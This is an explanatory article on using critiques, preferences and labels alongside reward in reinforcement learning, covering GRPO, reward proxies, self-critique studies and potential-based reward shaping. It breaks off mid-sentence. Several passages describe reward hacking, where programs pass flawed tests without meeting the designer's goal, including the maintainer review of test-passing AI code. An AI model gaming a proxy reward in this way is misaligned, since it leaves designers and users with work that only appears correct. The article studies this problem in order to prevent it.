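# Additional Evaluative Feedback in Reinforcement Learning: Critiques, Preferences and Labels Used Alongside Reward

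## Reward, target objective and additional feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to get more reward from later actions. The method has long been used in games and robot control. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, calls it the standard tool for improving the reasoning of language models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

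Additional evaluative feedback is judgement of an agent's behaviour or output that is used in training alongside a reward. It can give detail that a single reward number leaves out. For example, a programmer who reads a failed program can often point to the faulty line, and a person watching a robot can approve of one movement and object to the next.

A language model learning to write programs might be asked for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Automatic tests run the model's program, and the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The additional feedback consists of comments on the program from a reviewer, who may be a person or a second model.

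### States, actions and the policy gradient

The usual vocabulary comes from problems with many steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces it with the example of a thermostat. The *state* $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, here the temperature of the room. The *action* $a_t$ is what the agent does in that state, here turning the heater on or off. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state, $s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$. The *reward* $r_t$ is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)$, where $\theta$ is the set of adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network.

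Training aims at reward over the whole episode. The *return* adds up the rewards from step $t$ onward and shrinks the later ones by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The *value* of a state is the return to expect from it if the agent keeps to its policy:

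$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

A cold room has a lower value than a warm one, since several steps must pass before any reward arrives. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ first and following the policy afterwards. In a cold room, turning the heater on has a positive advantage.

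The *policy gradient* is the direction of parameter change that most increases the expected return $J$. In its common form it reads

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The second factor is the direction that makes action $a_t$ more likely. The advantage sets how far to go in that direction, and a negative advantage reverses it. Subtracting the value $V$ does not change the average gradient, because any number that depends only on the state cancels out, but it makes estimates from a few samples much less noisy. Many algorithms therefore train a second network, called the *critic*, to predict $V$. The critic forecasts reward. It is unrelated to critiques and contains no outside judgement of the work.

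The setup is usually simpler for language models. In the standard version that Lambert describes, the prompt is the state, the complete answer is one action, and there is no discounting. The return is then the reward for the answer, and the advantage is that reward minus the model's average reward for the same prompt.

### Four answers to one question

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, estimates that average without a critic. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean:

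$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Suppose the model writes four programs for the median task. The first is correct. The second returns the mean, the third doesn't sort the list, and the fourth sorts it but returns the entry one place past the median. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25, so the advantages are 0.75, -0.25, -0.25 and -0.25. The update makes the first program more likely and the others less likely.

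The fourth program is one or two keystrokes from correct and the second is based on a misreading of the task, yet both receive the same advantage. The algorithm also applies a program's advantage to every token in it (tokens are the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time), so the fourth program's correct sorting line becomes less likely along with its faulty line.

The original version of GRPO then divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.43, which gives roughly 1.73 and -0.58. Lambert notes that this division biases training by giving extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, but that without it, a lone success on a hard question counts for less, even though it may be just what the model should learn from.

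If all four programs fail, the mean and every advantage are 0, so the question contributes nothing to the gradient. The four attempts have used computing time without changing the parameters. The same happens if all four programs are correct, though less is lost in that case. For the version with division, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the size of a question's contribution scales with $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, where $k$ is the number of correct answers among the $G$ attempts. This is 0 when all attempts succeed or all fail, 0.43 for one success in four, and 0.5 for an even split.

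If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $K$ attempts in a group fail is $(1-p)^K$. For groups of 16, *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates this chance as about 0.185 when the success rate is 10 per cent and 0.028 when it is 20 per cent. By the same formula it is 0.85 when the success rate is 1 per cent, so the hardest questions are wasted most often. Beliaev reports that ordinary GRPO solved only about 35 per cent of one set of hard mathematics problems within sixteen attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of -0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of questions on which every answer failed and the model's relative performance. This correlation is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, since a worse model will fail more questions whatever made it worse.

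### What the tests measure and what the designer wants

The reward may not measure success, although this report has treated it that way so far. The *base reward* is the numerical reward the learner would train on without further feedback. In the programming example, it is the test result. The *target objective* is what the designer wants the trained policy to achieve, such as writing programs that return the right median for every list and that a colleague could maintain. The *additional signal* is any judgement of the learner's behaviour from a source other than the base reward, such as the reviewer's comments.

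The relation between base reward and target objective can take two forms, and they call for different uses of the reviewer.

The base reward may be right but sparse. It is right if the policies that earn the most base reward are also the best by the target objective. It is sparse if success is so rare that most attempts provide no usable information, as with the group of four failures. A reviewer can help by noting that the fourth program was close to passing and the second was not. The tests are still the standard for correctness, so a reviewer who praises a program that fails them is mistaken.

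Alternatively, the base reward may be a flawed proxy for the target. For example, if the tests for a median function contain only lists of odd length, a program that sorts the list and returns the middle entry passes all of them. It is still wrong for a list of four numbers, where the median is the average of the two middle entries. GRPO gives this program the same positive advantage as a correct one. If the reviewer objects to the program, the objection provides information about the target that the tests lack, and overruling the reviewer would discard it. Scoring high on the training signal while failing on the target is called reward hacking.

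*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "assisted" reinforcement learning, where outside help makes it easier to learn a task that a reward already defines, from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the feedback itself defines the task. Learning from a sparse but correct reward with additional feedback fits the assisted category. A flawed reward falls between the two, because the tests provide part of the information about the target and the reviewer provides another part.

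Real tests do fall short in this way. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to grade solutions to programming problems from open-source projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares those test results with the judgements of people who maintain such projects. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. Roughly half of those that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project, even after METR adjusted for noise in the maintainers' own decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work in response to comments, so the study does not establish a limit on what agents can do.

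Tests can also reject correct programs. A project's tests are often written to check one particular change, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that they can then be too strict as a general standard for solving the task. A correct program that solves the task differently can get a reward of 0.

Whether a reward is correct depends on the target as well as the reward. If the designer only wants programs that pass a given set of tests, rewarding passes is correct by definition, and the only problem is that the reward may be sparse. The same tests are a proxy if the designer wants code that maintainers would accept. One training run can have both problems, with some hard tasks that every program fails and some easy tasks that an incorrect program passes.

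### Forms of feedback

The judgements that people and models add to a reward differ in who makes them, what they are about and when they arrive. These are the forms that matter most for training alongside a reward:

| Form | Who gives it | What it judges | When | In the programming example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of an action | A person watching the agent | One action, or the last few | While the agent acts | A thumbs-up when the model decides to sort the list |
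| Comparison | A person or another model | Two or more attempts, against each other | After the attempts | "The fourth program is better than the second" |
| Step label | A person or a trained grader | Each step of one attempt | Usually after the attempt | "Sorting: correct. Choice of index: wrong" |
| Written critique | A person or another model | One attempt, or any part of it | After an attempt, often before a second try | "The index is one too high for lists of odd length" |

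Published classifications make finer distinctions. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and identified nine dimensions. Kaufmann and colleagues adapt an earlier version of that scheme and use six. Some dimensions mainly concern interface design, such as whether people volunteer feedback or answer a query. Others directly affect what an algorithm can do with the feedback.

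Intent is one of these. Evaluative feedback conveys how good the behaviour was, instructive feedback conveys what to do, and descriptive feedback supplies background such as a rule or a constraint. A reviewer's comment can do all three: "The result is wrong for lists of odd length. Subtract one from the index. Never reorder the caller's own list." The first sentence evaluates, the second instructs and the third gives a rule. The term "critique" is used in two ways. Both surveys use it for a judgement of a single piece of behaviour, often just good or bad, and Kaufmann and colleagues put written comments in a separate class, natural language, whose intent they label descriptive. Work on language models commonly uses "critique" for the written comment itself. A critique in that sense is evaluative feedback that may also contain instructions and rules, and methods for learning from critiques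 differ in how much of this content they use.

Feedback can also be absolute or relative. A reviewer who scores programs one at a time has to keep the same standard from one day to the next. Comparing two programs is easier to do consistently because each is judged against the other, but the choice gives at most one bit of information.

Feedback also differs in how much behaviour each judgement covers. *Outcome feedback* is one judgement of a whole attempt, given at its end, and *process feedback* consists of separate judgements of intermediate steps. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, judging a long stretch of behaviour gives people more context but leaves unclear which part led to the judgement, while step-by-step judgements are easier to learn from but tedious to give.

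Metz and colleagues also ask whether the feedback is the only source of the learning signal or supplements another source, such as a reward from the environment. Kaufmann and colleagues limit their survey to methods in which human feedback is the only source of truth about the objective, excluding guidance that supplements a given objective. RLHF in that sense has no base reward for the feedback to agree or conflict with, so its results should be checked before anyone applies them to a model that learns from both tests and a reviewer.

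In the formal scheme of Metz and colleagues, evaluative feedback attaches a value to behaviour that the agent produced. Demonstrations instead provide the teacher's own behaviour, which is assumed to be good or nearly so, and the teacher must therefore be able to do the task and not just judge it. Kaufmann and colleagues add that learners that infer a reward from demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator, that demonstrations generally do not identify which reward the demonstrator had in mind, and that people often demonstrate something other than what they want a machine to do.

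Demonstrations have a clear strength when all four median programs fail. A reviewer who writes out the corrected function shows the model a working program, which an evaluation cannot do, although it can rank the failures.

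## New information or a better learning algorithm

A training run can improve because the learner receives new evidence about what the designer wants, or because it makes better use of the evidence it already had. The two are easy to confuse because both can raise the final score, and both often appear in the code as an extra term in the reward or the advantage.

A signal is additional, rather than part of a better learning algorithm, if it gives the learner information about the target objective that the learner could not compute from the states, actions and base rewards it already has.

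Suppose the median task doesn't specify what to do with an empty list, and no test contains one. The designer wants the function to raise an error in that case, but returning a blank value would be just as reasonable, and the test results would be the same either way. A reviewer who writes "raise an error on an empty list" provides information that the learner would not get from another week of computation on the same test results.

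### The test in bits

Let $U$ be the target objective, which the learner does not fully know, and let $F$ be the proposed signal. Let $D$ be everything the learner already has: states, actions, base rewards and, for a pretrained language model, the parameters it starts with, since these hold a great deal of knowledge about what people usually want. The signal passes the test if

$$I(F;U\mid D) = H(U\mid D) - H(U\mid D,F) > 0$$

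The entropy $H(U\mid D)$ measures in bits how uncertain the target remains given $D$. The *conditional mutual information*, $H(U\mid D) - H(U\mid D,F)$, is the average amount by which $F$ reduces that uncertainty. If the two ways of handling an empty list are equally likely given $D$, the remaining uncertainty is one bit. Feedback from a reviewer who is always right provides the full bit, compared with about 0.53 bits from one who is right nine times in ten and zero from one who answers at random.

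A signal adds no information about $U$ if the learner could have produced it alone, meaning $F = g(D,\xi)$ for some procedure $g$ and some random numbers $\xi$ unrelated to $U$. With $D$ fixed, $F$ varies only with $\xi$, so observing $F$ does not change the probabilities of $U$, and the mutual information between $F$ and $U$ given $D$ is zero. This is a form of the data-processing inequality, which *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) treats as a limit on what any processing of fixed inputs can reveal.

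The learner can be uncertain about $U$ even when the base reward is correct, because it has received rewards only for the programs it has tried. A hint about which untried programs would pass therefore gives it information about $U$. Further attempts also provide information, but through the base reward, by enlarging $D$.

The test measures how much information the feedback carries, not whether it helps the learner. A reviewer who always stated the opposite of what the designer wanted would supply a full bit, but a learner that took the comments at face value would be wrong every time.

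### Baselines, bonuses and replay

Subtracting a baseline $b(s)$ from the return fails the test, since the learner computes the baseline from its own record. Its expected contribution to the policy gradient is also exactly zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] = b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)} = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

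The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their sum has no gradient.

The baseline changes the noise in the gradient estimates. For example, a thermostat policy might have one parameter, the log-odds of turning the heater on, with both actions equally likely and returns of 10 for "on" and 9 for "off". The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is 0.5 for "on" and -0.5 for "off", so single samples give gradient estimates of 5 and -4.5, which average 0.25. Subtracting a baseline of 9.5 from the returns makes both estimates 0.25.

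The proof requires a baseline that does not depend on the sampled action, and GRPO's group mean violates this condition slightly because it includes the answer's own reward. The argument still holds because the advantage $r_i - \bar r$ equals $\frac{G-1}{G}$ times the difference between $r_i$ and the mean of the other answers' rewards, which is a valid baseline. With four answers, the expected gradient keeps its direction and shrinks by a quarter.

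A learned critic fits its predictions to rewards in $D$, so it adds no information either. Unlike a simple baseline, however, it can bias the gradient when its predictions are bad, because many algorithms use them in place of rewards that have not yet arrived. Reward normalisation rescales numbers the learner already has, and replay trains again on stored experience. A step score that the learner estimates from final outcomes is also a function of $D$, and one family of added rewards is equivalent to changing the initial value estimates.

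An entropy bonus adds $\beta H(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s))$ to the objective, which discourages the policy from settling on one action too early. The learner computes it from its own action probabilities alone, so the bonus carries no information about the target. It can still move the learner away from the target, because it changes which policy is best. In a one-step task, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{r(a)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and two possible programs, one passing and one failing, that policy gives the failing program a probability of about 12 per cent.

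Curiosity bonuses are harder to classify. A common version trains a model to predict the next state and gives the agent a bonus equal to the prediction error, $\lVert \hat s_{t+1} - s_{t+1}\rVert^2$. This bonus is a training signal because it alters the gradient, but it does not evaluate what the agent did. A household robot would receive it for finding a new room and also for knocking over a new vase. The bonus helps indirectly, by leading the agent to unfamiliar places where it collects base rewards it would otherwise have missed. Any new information comes from those rewards. Auxiliary prediction tasks, such as forecasting the next camera image or a program's output, help a network form useful internal features, but their targets record only what happened, not whether it was good.

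### Critics and critiques

A critic and a critique can differ on the same program without either being faulty, because the critic is trained to predict the base reward and the critique is judged against the target. If the tests contain only lists of odd length, a perfectly trained critic gives the highest possible value to a program that always returns the middle entry of the sorted list, while a good critique identifies the program as flawed. More training brings the critic closer to the base reward, including that reward's mistakes.

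*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of feedback in natural language, adds to the confusion by also using "critic" for a separately trained model that evaluates another model's reasoning. Such a model can supply critiques, unlike the value network inside a reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Error messages, reference answers and earlier successes

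Programming environments often return more than pass or fail. In the coding environment used in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), a failed program can produce a report of a division by zero on line 73, together with the input that caused it. If the base reward is just 0, this report adds new information, most clearly by revealing a hidden test input. The rest of the report is borderline, because anyone who has that input and can trace the program by hand could find the line. A compiler error about a missing bracket is also borderline, because the mistake is already visible in the code.

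Error messages also can't make up for a base reward that is a flawed proxy for the target. They help the learner pass the tests, so they carry no information about the target beyond what the tests cover. For example, if the tests use only lists of odd length, the error messages won't reveal mistakes on lists of even length.

A judge with access to a reference answer passes the test as long as the learner lacks that answer. The information comes from the reference, so a copy of the learner could serve as the judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) confirms that a missing input limits what a language-model judge can do. But if the base reward already compares the final answer with the same reference, a verdict of "right" or "wrong" only repeats the reward. A comment on where the attempt departs from the reference adds more, partly because it reveals some of the reference.

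Showing the model a successful attempt as feedback on a failed one adds no new information, since both attempts and their rewards are already in $D$. Hübotter and colleagues nevertheless beat GRPO this way in runs with no feedback beyond the reward. This was possible because GRPO uses only the successful attempt's reward and ignores what can be learned from its text about the failed one.

### A model criticising its own work

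Self-critique without outside input has the form $g(D,\xi)$, so by construction it adds no new information. Whether it still helps is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on the task.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to reconsider their answers. The gains were largest on SAT problems, where the model must assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true. A solution is hard to find but can be checked by substitution. Mistral Large rose from 35 to 65 per cent correct, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 61 to 83. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from 34.2 to 35.4 per cent, which was not significant. Revision corrected 10.6 per cent of all its answers and changed 9.3 per cent from right to wrong.

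The balance between repairs and damage also depends on how good the first answers were. If a share $q$ of them is right, and revision repairs a wrong answer with probability $\rho$ and spoils a right one with probability $h$, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-q)\rho - qh$$

so revision helps only if $q < \rho/(\rho+h)$. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured these rates for 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks and found that a second pass lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 settings. On a reading benchmark, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35 per cent of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4 per cent of its right ones, which sounds like a good trade. But the break-even point at those rates is about 87 per cent, and 89 per cent of the first answers were already right, so the model lost 1.1 points. One outside bit per answer, saying whether it was wrong, would have turned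 the loss into a gain of about 3.7 points.

Self-critique helps least when the model lacks a fact. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, found that it improved nothing in chemistry tasks and raised the error rate for formation energies, a property of compounds, from 31 to 38 per cent. Checking claims against databases and returning the recorded value cut errors in molecular formulas from 22 to 4 per cent, mostly in the two open-weight models, since the two closed ones already made few such errors. A warning without the value helped much less. When a detector flagged formation energies but supplied no reference value, only 46 per cent of the regenerated answers were right.

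Another obstacle is that a checker can share the blind spots of the model it checks. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models as checkers of answers about medical images. All six accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, even after adjustment for how lenient each checker was and how easily each model's errors were accepted overall. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted faults in good answers and had Gemini 3 Flash choose between repaired and unrepaired versions. It chose correctly in 87.7 per cent of cases where it could fix the fault unaided, but in 72.2 per cent of cases where it had needed a hint.

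A model can miss its own errors even when it has the information needed to detect them. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a classifier trained on a model's internal states separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for the model's own assessment. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports Tsui's finding that 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors in outside input, with an average "blind spot" rate of 64.5 per cent. Better algorithms could in principle close both gaps without any new information.

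Outside sources of information help, but unevenly. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents that could run commands, so their checks produced new observations. The agents checked nearly every solution but caught only 61 per cent of the wrong ones, and they repaired 49 per cent of those they caught. Even so, the work they did after a first complete solution raised their success rate by 25 percentage points on average.

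A second model adds knowledge stored in different parameters. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents. One review by the model that had written the material plus one by another model found 56.7 per cent of the errors, against 42.7 per cent for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the advantage may come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. Song also cites evidence that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, which makes a second opinion less useful than it appears.

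### Training on a model's own verdicts

Training repeats the verdict over thousands of updates. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed rewards that a model generates from its own confidence or from a majority vote among its answers. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. Optimising fully against a majority-vote reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the current policy, gives a new probability $p'$ with

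$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a 60 per cent majority becomes 80 per cent. Actual updates move it only part of the way towards 80 per cent, and the formula does not depend on whether the majority is right.

The experiments fit this. He and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. On a large problem set, majority-vote training at first kept pace with training on true answers, but accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, although training on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that confidence rewards collapsed in every setting and that majority voting worked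 only for models specialised in mathematics. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) traced the problem to excess reward for confident mistakes and reduced it by pooling the verdicts of diverse models.

One self-generated reward held up better. In experiments by He and colleagues, models checked their own solutions to an arithmetic puzzle in which given numbers must combine to reach a target, and performance kept improving without collapse. They class this reward as external, alongside compilers and proof checkers. Under the information test, however, it does not count as external. The puzzle states the numbers and the target, so the model already has what determines whether a solution is correct, and the gain came from computation.

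### When computation does the work of information

This result and the SAT gains support a serious objection to the test, which is that a real learner has limited time and can benefit from a calculation just as it can from a fact. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* with AlphaZero, a program that learned superhuman chess from the rules alone. Apart from random choices, a short description of the rules and the algorithm determines the trained program. Classical information theory therefore implies that the program learned almost nothing, but its parameters hold megabytes of useful strategy.

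They instead measure information relative to an observer with a time limit $T$. Among all programs that run within the limit, $P^*$ is the one that minimises its own length plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of $P^*$ is the *epiplexity*, the structure this observer can learn, and the remaining bits are noise to the observer. By this measure, computation can create information. They prove that a pseudorandom generator, which deterministically stretches $k$ random bits into $n$, adds nearly $n-k$ bits of apparent randomness for an observer limited to polynomial time. Those bits are useless noise, but other simple rules generate patterns that a language model can gradually learn to predict. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) similarly defines learnable information relative to a learner's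 capacity and computation.

The same idea yields a graded form of the test. Let $L_T(U\mid D)$ be the lowest expected log loss, in bits, that any predictor of the target can reach within time $T$. The worth of a signal to that learner is

$$L_T(U\mid D) - L_T(U\mid D,F)$$

which becomes the original $I(F;U\mid D)$ when time is unlimited. For a limited learner it can be positive even if $F$ is a pure function of $D$.

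On this scale, ordinary review comments lose value as the learner improves. "The index is one too high" follows from the program and the meaning of "median", so it helps a weak model but gives a perfect reasoner no new information. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a similar pattern with planted faults. Feedback raised the repair rate of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 43 to 78 per cent, but that of the stronger Gemini 3 Flash only from 86 to 96 per cent. By contrast, "Raise an error on an empty list" gives one bit to both the weak model and the perfect reasoner, because neither could work out the designer's choice by reasoning.

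Information and computation therefore differ only in degree when we ask how much a signal helps a particular learner. But more computation can only bring a learner closer to everything that $D$ implies, not beyond it. Computation was enough for AlphaZero because the rules of chess determine who has won, so its base reward was correct. If the base reward omits something the designer cares about, and the initial parameters do not determine it either, more computation makes the learner better at collecting the reward without reducing its uncertainty about the target. Only a source with access to something outside $D$, such as a database, a hidden test or the designer, can reduce that uncertainty.

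## Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The simplest way to use a reviewer's judgement in training is to turn it into a number and add it to the base reward, which is called reward shaping. The learner trains on $R+F$, where $R$ is the base reward and $F$ is the bonus, which might come from a person's approval, a rule of thumb or a second model.

A badly chosen bonus can teach an agent the wrong behaviour even when the base reward is right. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes a robot footballer that gets a bonus for getting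 the ball, so it vibrates against the ball and never tries to score.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe from this problem whatever the environment.

### The theorem

Give each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*. Any bounded score will do, such as minus the distance to the goal, or a reviewer's opinion of how promising a half-written program looks. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the discounted change in potential:

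$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ must be the learner's discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that, for any potential, a policy is optimal for $R+F$ exactly when it is optimal for $R$.

The proof consists of adding up the bonuses. Over an episode that visits states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, the total discounted bonus is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

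Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel (mathematicians call this a telescoping sum). The term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ vanishes if the last state has a potential of zero. It also vanishes in a task that never ends, because $\gamma^N$ shrinks towards zero. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent does not choose where it starts. The bonus therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount:

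$$V'^{\pi}(s) = V^{\pi}(s)-\Phi(s), \qquad Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

From any given starting state, the ranking of all policies also stays the same, as do the differences in value between them, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that for any bonus without this form there is some environment, meaning some set of transition probabilities and base rewards, in which adding the bonus makes an inferior policy optimal. This result applies to bonuses that must be safe without any knowledge of the environment, and it does not imply that every other bonus does harm. Grześ (2017) points out in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that when the transition probabilities are known, any bonus whose expected size is the same for every action in every state can be added to a never-ending task without changing the best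 policy. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

### A loop that pays better than the goal

In a world with two states, A and B, and a goal, an agent can move from A to B, and from B either to the goal or back to A. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. A designer who wants to encourage progress adds a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal.

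| | Base reward | Plain bonus added | Potential-based bonus added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 | -1 |
| B to goal | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Finishing, from A | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Looping for ever, from A | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, finishing is worth $1+0.9\times 4=4.6$. Looping between A and B earns 1 on every second step, which adds up to $1/(1-0.81)\approx 5.26$, so the best policy is now to keep looping and never reach the goal, much as the cyclist did.

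The last column uses the potentials $\Phi(A)=0$, $\Phi(B)=1$ and $\Phi(\text{goal})=0$. Moving to B adds a reward of $0.9\times 1-0=0.9$, and going back adds $-1$. The $-1$ comes one step later, so it is discounted to $-0.9$ and the loop adds up to zero. Finishing gives $0.9+0.9\times(3-1)=2.7$, the same as without the added rewards.

Parr notes that people sometimes leave out the discount factor inside $F$. Suppose the potential of B is 10 and the bonus is simply $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. The agent gains 10 on entering B and loses 10 on going back, but the loss comes a step later and counts for only 9. Each loop has a net gain of 1, so looping is again worth about 5.26, while finishing is worth 3.7.

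The same world shows the limits of the converse, because the plain bonus does no harm there if the goal is worth 4 instead of 3. Finishing with the bonus is then worth 5.5, more than the loop. The designer would have to know the environment to be sure that the bonus is harmless.

### Where the guarantee breaks

In tasks that end, the leftover term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ can change which policy is best. Grześ gives an example with two final states. The first has a base reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a base reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of zero, the agent gets $1000\gamma$ for entering the first and $100+10\gamma$ for entering the second, so it prefers the first, despite its base reward of 0, whenever $\gamma$ exceeds $10/99$, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops fixes this, as long as it is also done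 for episodes that stop only because time has run out. If time runs out while the agent is at B, B's potential must be zero on that occasion, though it can remain 1 in the middle of other episodes.

The same condition explains why adding a fixed bonus $c$ to every step leaves the best policy unchanged in some tasks but not in others. In a task that never ends, this bonus is equivalent to potential-based shaping with a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. If the agent can end the episode, a positive $c$ rewards it for delaying that.

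Potentials may also change during training, for example because a reviewer's opinion of a state improves. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives if the learner uses each state's potential as it stood when the agent arrived there:

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s',t')-\Phi(s,t)$$

Suppose the agent receives 0.9 for entering B while B has a potential of 1, and the potential then falls to 0 before the agent leaves. Under this rule, the agent still loses 1 when it returns to A. If the program used the new potential instead, the agent could leave without a penalty and keep the 0.9. The potential does not have to converge, and Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated their result with potentials that stayed random.

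A potential that depends only on the state can express "B is a good place to be" but not advice about actions, such as "sort the list first". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore let the potential depend on the action as well, with $F=\gamma\Phi(s',a')-\Phi(s,a)$. The sum still telescopes, but it leaves $-\Phi(s_0,a_0)$, which depends on the agent's first action and so can change which policy is best.

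Suppose two actions are worth 3 and 2, and an adviser correctly gives the better one a potential of 2 and the other a potential of 0. The shaped values $Q'(s,a)$ are then $3-2=1$ and $2-0=2$, so the advice leads an agent that picks the higher value to take the worse action. To choose correctly, the agent must add the potential back whenever it selects an action, by maximising $Q'(s,a)+\Phi(s,a)$.

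### Converting any feedback into a potential

People seldom give feedback as potentials. An adviser may want to encourage one action in two states without knowing whether the first state leads to the second. If the adviser gives the action a potential of 1 in both states and there is no discounting, an agent that takes it twice in a row gets a bonus of $1-1=0$ for the first time, so the encouragement disappears.

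Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed an automatic conversion. Write the feedback as a reward $R^\dagger(s,a)$ of any form. Alongside its ordinary value estimates, the agent learns a second table $\Phi(s,a)$, which it trains on the *negative* of the feedback:

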